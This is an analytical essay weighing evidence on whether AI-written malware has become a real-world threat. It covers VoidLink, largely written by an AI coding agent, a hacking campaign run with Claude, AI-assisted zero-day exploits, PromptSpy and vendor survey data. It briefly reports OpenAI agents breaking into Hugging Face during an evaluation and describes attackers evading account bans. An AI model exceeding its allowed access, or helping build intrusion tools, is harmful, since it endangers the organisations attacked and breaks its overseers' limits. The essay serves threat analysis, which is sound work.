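Goodin also asked what use all this automation was if so few attacks succeeded. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Nobody has published how often skilled human spies succeed against 30 large companies and government agencies, and the rate may well be low. Anthropic also cut the campaign short by banning accounts over ten days, and it counted only the intrusions it could confirm. A spy agency can accept many failures if each attempt takes little effort. But without a baseline, Anthropic cannot show that the hackers did better with Claude than they would have without it, only that people did less of the work.

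### The comparison with Metasploit

Researchers in Goodin's November article compared AI with Metasploit, a free toolkit from the early 2000s that packages ready-made attacks on known flaws. Criminals use it, as do security testers checking a client's defences. In the researchers' view, AI likewise saves attackers time without making them much more dangerous.

Google Threat Intelligence Group makes the same comparison, but only for skilled attackers, for whom it says AI is a helpful framework similar to Metasploit or Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for simulating attacks. In the next sentence it adds that AI also lets less capable attackers develop sophisticated tools, whatever their technical knowledge or language proficiency, so anyone who cites the comparison as reassurance also has to address this claim.

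Metasploit gives its users prewritten attacks, whereas a model can explain an unfamiliar system and write code to fit it. One suspected Chinese group used Gemini to find its way around cloud systems it did not know. An Iranian group that Google tracks as TEMP.Zagros moved from public tools to custom malware and used Gemini to help with the research. Google's researchers called this an evolution in the group's capability.

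But TEMP.Zagros also pasted in a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Unlike Metasploit, a commercial model lets the company that runs it watch what an attacker does and close his account, at least until he switches to a model that runs on his own computer.

Evidence from the criminal market partly supports the comparison. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that sellers on underground forums advertised many AI tools as having much the same abilities as conventional ones. Nearly all the notable AI tools were advertised as helping with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malware. Adverts are poor evidence of what a product can do, but these suggest that sellers expected customers to want convenience more than new capabilities. Google did not measure how many unskilled attackers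 AI had helped, and the ransomware seller Anthropic described is a single example, which is not enough to show a trend.

### Who gains from which claim

Goodin has good reason to suspect the companies' motives. A company that investigates its own customers decides which cases the public hears about, and outsiders rarely see the rest. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its published cases were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. A reader who took them as representative would overestimate how capable the average attacker was. In the espionage report, Anthropic also argued that the abilities behind the attack made Claude crucial for defence, which made the report partly a recommendation of its own product.

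Critics went further. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", heise online reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him, according to The Stack. LeCun meant that Anthropic hoped for rules that would burden its competitors. Meta was one of those competitors and stood to gain if the senator believed him. Marketing alone also doesn't account for the downside to Anthropic of announcing that its own product had broken into government agencies.

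Companies that sell existing defences also have commercial interests, and both alarm and reassurance can help their sales. Check Point, which later declared a new era of AI-written malware, sells protection against malware. Kraemer, who said in O'Flaherty's feature for Assured Intelligence (2025) that PromptLock and QuietVault would have "limited to no impact" on defenders, works for a company that sells security training. ConnectWise gave both messages in one blog post, calling AI-written malware easy to spot and then advertising a service for spotting threats. Bugcrowd, whose business depends on human hackers, reported that AI had made hacking more accessible to newcomers, but also that only 22 percent of its hackers thought AI outperformed people.

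If a commercial interest were enough to discredit a claim, we would have to reject most of the reassuring evidence along with the alarming evidence, including some that Goodin's argument depends on. ESET had the same commercial interest when it exaggerated the danger of PromptLock as when it correctly suspected that the samples were a proof of concept.

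## Whether AI-written malware has become a real-world threat

Goodin's phrase "real-world threat" covers whether AI can write malware of professional quality, whether such malware reaches victims, and whether it gets past their existing defences. Malware can meet one of these tests without meeting the others, since a well-written program may never leave its author's computer and a crude one may still infect thousands of unprotected machines. A case from early 2026 is strong evidence against Goodin on capability. The evidence on spread and evasion mostly favours him, but it is weaker than the headline figures make it appear.

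### VoidLink

On 13 January 2026 Goodin reported on VoidLink, a newly discovered tool for attacking Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers. He repeated the judgement in Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) that it was "far more advanced than typical" Linux malware. VoidLink lets an attacker control many infected machines from one web page. A hidden program on each machine, called an implant, carries out the attacker's commands and can load plugins for particular jobs. The researchers counted 37 plugins, including some for stealing passwords, spreading to other machines and wiping logs. The implant also checks which security products are present and acts more cautiously on a closely watched machine.

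The researchers first thought highly skilled developers had written VoidLink and assumed that a team had spent months on it. A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reported that AI had written almost all of it, probably under one person's direction. The researchers' mistake comes close to a blind test of Goodin's premise that AI-made malware falls far below the professional standard, because specialists examined the malware without knowing that AI had written it and took it for professional work.

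The developer had left a folder of working files open on a server. It included files from TRAE, an AI coding tool made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The researchers think the work went like this:

1. The developer gave the model a sketch of the design and a small amount of existing code.
2. The model drew up a plan for three imaginary teams of programmers, with schedules, coding rules and tests.
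3. A coding agent, which is a model that can write and run code by itself, carried out the plan in stages that each ended in working code.

The earliest plan dates from 27 November 2025. The plans described VoidLink as a 30-week project, but according to a test report in the folder, it was working by 4 December and had more than 88,000 lines of code. The code followed the coding rules almost exactly. When the researchers gave a model the same specifications, it produced code that resembled VoidLink's, which shows only that a model could have written it. The speed is stronger evidence that one did, because nobody writes 12,000 lines of working code a day by hand.

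However, the speed depends on how much the developer already had. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, knows of VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025. Its researchers think the attackers were using version 1.0 then and that the leaked plans describe version 2.0. If so, the developer may have spent that week using the model to rebuild an existing tool, already knowing what it should do.

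VoidLink was also less polished than "advanced" suggests. The samples were unfinished builds, and one plugin could not have worked. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing found start-up phases numbered up to eight, with two phase fives and no phase seven. The implant also contained debugging messages that a professional would normally remove. Downing concluded that a person had checked little of the code. These flaws made the code untidy, but he still called the implant fully functional, whereas PromptFlux, one of Google's five samples, could not compromise a device.

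Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* draws on another leak, which contained source code for the part of VoidLink that hides it from administrators. Comments in the code explain steps that would be obvious to any expert, and some compare approaches, much as a model does when it reasons in writing. But the leak also contained ten successive attempts at one component, along with files built for particular versions of Linux. Elastic's researchers concluded that a person had set the requirements and tested the results on real systems while a model wrote and fixed the code.

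It is less clear how much skill that person needed. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) credits the developer with deep security knowledge, but Elastic Security Labs concluded that moderate knowledge of Linux would now be enough to build such a tool. If Check Point is right, AI makes a few experts faster, but if Elastic is right, it could create many more capable attackers. The quality of the code cannot settle the question because a model wrote most of it, and one developer is too small a sample anyway.

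Check Point Research declared that VoidLink marked a new era, but it largely agreed with Goodin about earlier AI-written malware. Its researchers wrote that the clearest cases had mostly involved less experienced attackers and had "not meaningfully raised the risk beyond regular attacks".

### Why AI authorship is hard to see

Programmers usually compile their source code into a file that a computer can run. This removes the comments, which tend to contain much of the evidence of AI authorship. An analyst who has only the compiled file must rely on its structure and any messages left inside, and a tidy human programmer could have produced both.

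The VoidLink implant that Downing examined has the same digital fingerprint as one of the files Check Point Research listed in its first report. Check Point's researchers had thought experts wrote it, while Downing thought a model wrote it with little supervision.

As a result, the known examples of AI-written malware come disproportionately from careless authors. Check Point Research asked how many other sophisticated tools AI had built without leaving any evidence. Nobody knows, and the difficulty of finding such tools is not evidence that there are many. Check Point later advised assuming from the outset that AI may have been involved, which is sensible for an investigator but doesn't help in counting cases.

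### Whether it reaches victims

Check Point Research had seen no VoidLink infections when it announced the discovery. In February 2026 Cisco Talos reported several victims from September 2025 to January 2026, mainly in the technology sector but also in finance. The attackers got in with stolen credentials or through flaws in Java software, and did not seem to use AI during the attacks.

Talos could not rule out that the VoidLink attacks were authorised security exercises. VoidLink records everything its operators do and offers a view-only account, features that would suit a company with legal obligations better than a criminal gang. Even if the victims were real, the attackers had apparently used the earlier version. Talos credited AI tools with VoidLink's fast development, but it is uncertain how much of that version a model wrote.

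Elastic Security Labs took two internet addresses in the leaked files as a sign that someone had used VoidLink on real targets. Downing found one of them written into the implant as the address of its control server, so it is better evidence of an attacker than of a victim.

Two surveys give a wider view. Unit 42 searched customers' computers for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Arctic Wolf, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, searched collections of malware for files with visible traces of AI.

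| | Unit 42 | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Files studied | 405 | 22,331 |
| Period | December 2024 to June 2025, for records from customers' computers | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Link with known attacks | 12 files found on customers' computers | 1.4 percent of files tied to known attackers or targeted attacks |
| Detection | All 12 set off alerts | 39 percent had no signature detections when collected |

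The 12 files are weaker evidence of AI-written malware than the number suggests, because Unit 42 counted any file with a connection to AI, even cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their names. Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think AI partly wrote. Unit 42 included the most widespread file, a fake recipe app found in more than 50 organisations, because of its AI branding. So the study's evidence that AI-written malware reached customers comes mostly from one family, FunkSec.

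A bigger problem is that the customer computer records in Unit 42's study, published in August 2026, end in June 2025, five months before Goodin's article. The records can support his account of the period they cover, but they don't show what happened afterwards. Some of the malware in the study may be newer than the records. Unit 42 mentions ransomware with a payment address from Bitcoin's first block. This sounds like PromptLock, which ESET did not discover until late August 2025.

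Unit 42 also searched for exact digital fingerprints, which change with even a tiny edit to a file. FunkSec's author produced seven versions in six days, so the search could easily miss other versions. It covered only one company's customers, all of whom had a security product. Still, if AI-written malware had been common in early 2025, a search for 405 known samples should have produced more than 12 matches.

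Arctic Wolf found far more files, but their presence in a malware collection does not show that they were used in attacks. The count jumped from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, which its researchers link to the release of R1, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It peaked at 2,454 in August and fell to 1,321 by February 2026. These figures are incomplete and depend on malware authors leaving traces, but they do not show the steady rise in volume that some of Goodin's critics might expect.

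The 1.4 percent figure is the share that Arctic Wolf could connect with known attackers or targeted attacks, not the share that did harm. It leaves out beginners stealing passwords for the first time, because they aren't yet known attackers. Several of the credential stealers had live channels to their operators when the researchers collected them. Those channels were ready to receive stolen data, but that doesn't show they had received any.

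Criminal forums offer another hint about who is using AI to write malware. Check Point Research found that most forum users still ask a model for malware as if typing a search query, and get unsophisticated results. Many want to run models on their own machines to avoid account bans, but one seller of hacking tools called this "more of a burden than something productive". Skilled attackers probably say less in public, so the forums are a better guide to beginners than to people like VoidLink's developer.

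### Whether it gets past defences

The surveys appear to disagree about evasion because they measured different things. Unit 42 checked whether its company's product, which also looks at behaviour, had raised an alert. The 39 percent in Arctic Wolf's study concerns antivirus products that rely on signatures. When Arctic Wolf's researchers ran a selection of the malware in a laboratory, the company's product blocked most samples before they could start and detected suspicious behaviour from some others. This result is not independent, because Arctic Wolf chose the samples and tested its own product.

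The 39 percent figure weakens Goodin's claim that even signatures catch such malware, but how much depends on what was in those files. Nearly a third of the matches came from a rule that looks for emoji in a simple type of Windows script. People also use AI to write harmless scripts with emoji, and collections of suspicious files can contain harmless ones. Other samples did not work, including some that crashed immediately because of how they tried to load a hacking tool, and an antivirus product that ignores a broken script has not really failed. Arctic Wolf's researchers took the figure as evidence of newly structured malware, and they were surely right about some of the files, but they examined only 92 files by hand.

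Unit 42's perfect score has the opposite weakness. Its list came from files that researchers or security products had already singled out, so it could not have included malware that no one had noticed.

VoidLink would be a better test because it was built to evade security products. Check Point Research and Cisco Talos now offer protection against it, but neither published results showing how security products performed against it when it was new.

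### Goodin's own test

Goodin had said he would watch for AI tools producing previously unknown capabilities. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had not yet seen government-backed hackers or propaganda groups achieve breakthroughs that fundamentally changed the threat. The report's main new example of malware, HonestCue, uses Gemini to write part of its code during an attack. Google's researchers thought one person or a small group was still developing it as a proof of concept.

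The stronger candidate came in May, when Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed a threat actor had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use the exploit in a mass attack on a popular tool for managing computer systems. It let an attacker who had a valid password skip two-factor authentication, the second login check. Needing a password limits the danger only slightly, since stolen passwords are easy to get.

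Google's researchers were highly confident that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script was full of textbook explanations and included a severity score that the model seemed to have made up. This is good evidence that a model helped write the script, but weaker evidence that one helped find the flaw. The researchers argued that the flaw, a mistaken exception in the login rules, was the sort that models detect and conventional scanners miss, but people find such mistakes too.

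It is unclear whether the exploit hurt anyone. Google's researchers said discovering it early may have prevented its use, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors had probably interfered with its use.

The exploit fails a strict reading of Goodin's test, because criminals were using zero-day exploits long before language models existed. It comes closer to meeting his standard for "operational impact", because defenders needed a patch, but every zero-day exploit requires one, whoever writes it. An exploit is also a way into a system rather than malware that runs there afterwards.

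PromptSpy, a program for spying on Android phones, comes closer to a new capability in malware itself. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Earlier phone-spying programs left that job largely to people. PromptSpy's operators can also replace its Gemini access key remotely, so disabling one key would not stop it permanently. This weakens Sancho's 2025 argument that malware that relies on an AI model was fragile. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PromptSpy and found no apps containing it in Google's official store. PromptSpy calls an AI model while it runs, but that is not evidence about how well AI writes malicious code.

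Two other programs, CanFail and LongStream, do contain AI-written code, and suspected Russian hackers used them against Ukrainian organisations. The AI wrote filler meant to make the programs look harmless. LongStream, for instance, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. Padding malware with useless code is an old trick, so these programs are evidence that the use of AI in malware is spreading, but not that it has produced new techniques.

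The May report also gives Goodin new grounds for criticism. Its summary describes a shift towards "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers, but in the section on disguising malware, the work is described as "often experimental". Goodin gave his November verdict before all these cases, and it is unclear whether he would still fully defend it.

### When the AI does the hacking

AI can also help attackers without writing malware, by finding flaws in software. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reports of flaws discovered by AI numbered in the single or double digits for most of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Defenders can use such discoveries to fix software, but attackers who find a flaw first can break into systems that have every available patch.

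In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws and turn them into working exploits without expert guidance, according to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic gave only a limited number of companies access, and Google concluded that the criminals behind the May exploit had most likely not used Mythos, Slashdot reported. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In both cases the AI did work that a human hacker would otherwise do, so Goodin's verdict on the quality of AI-made malware does not cover them.
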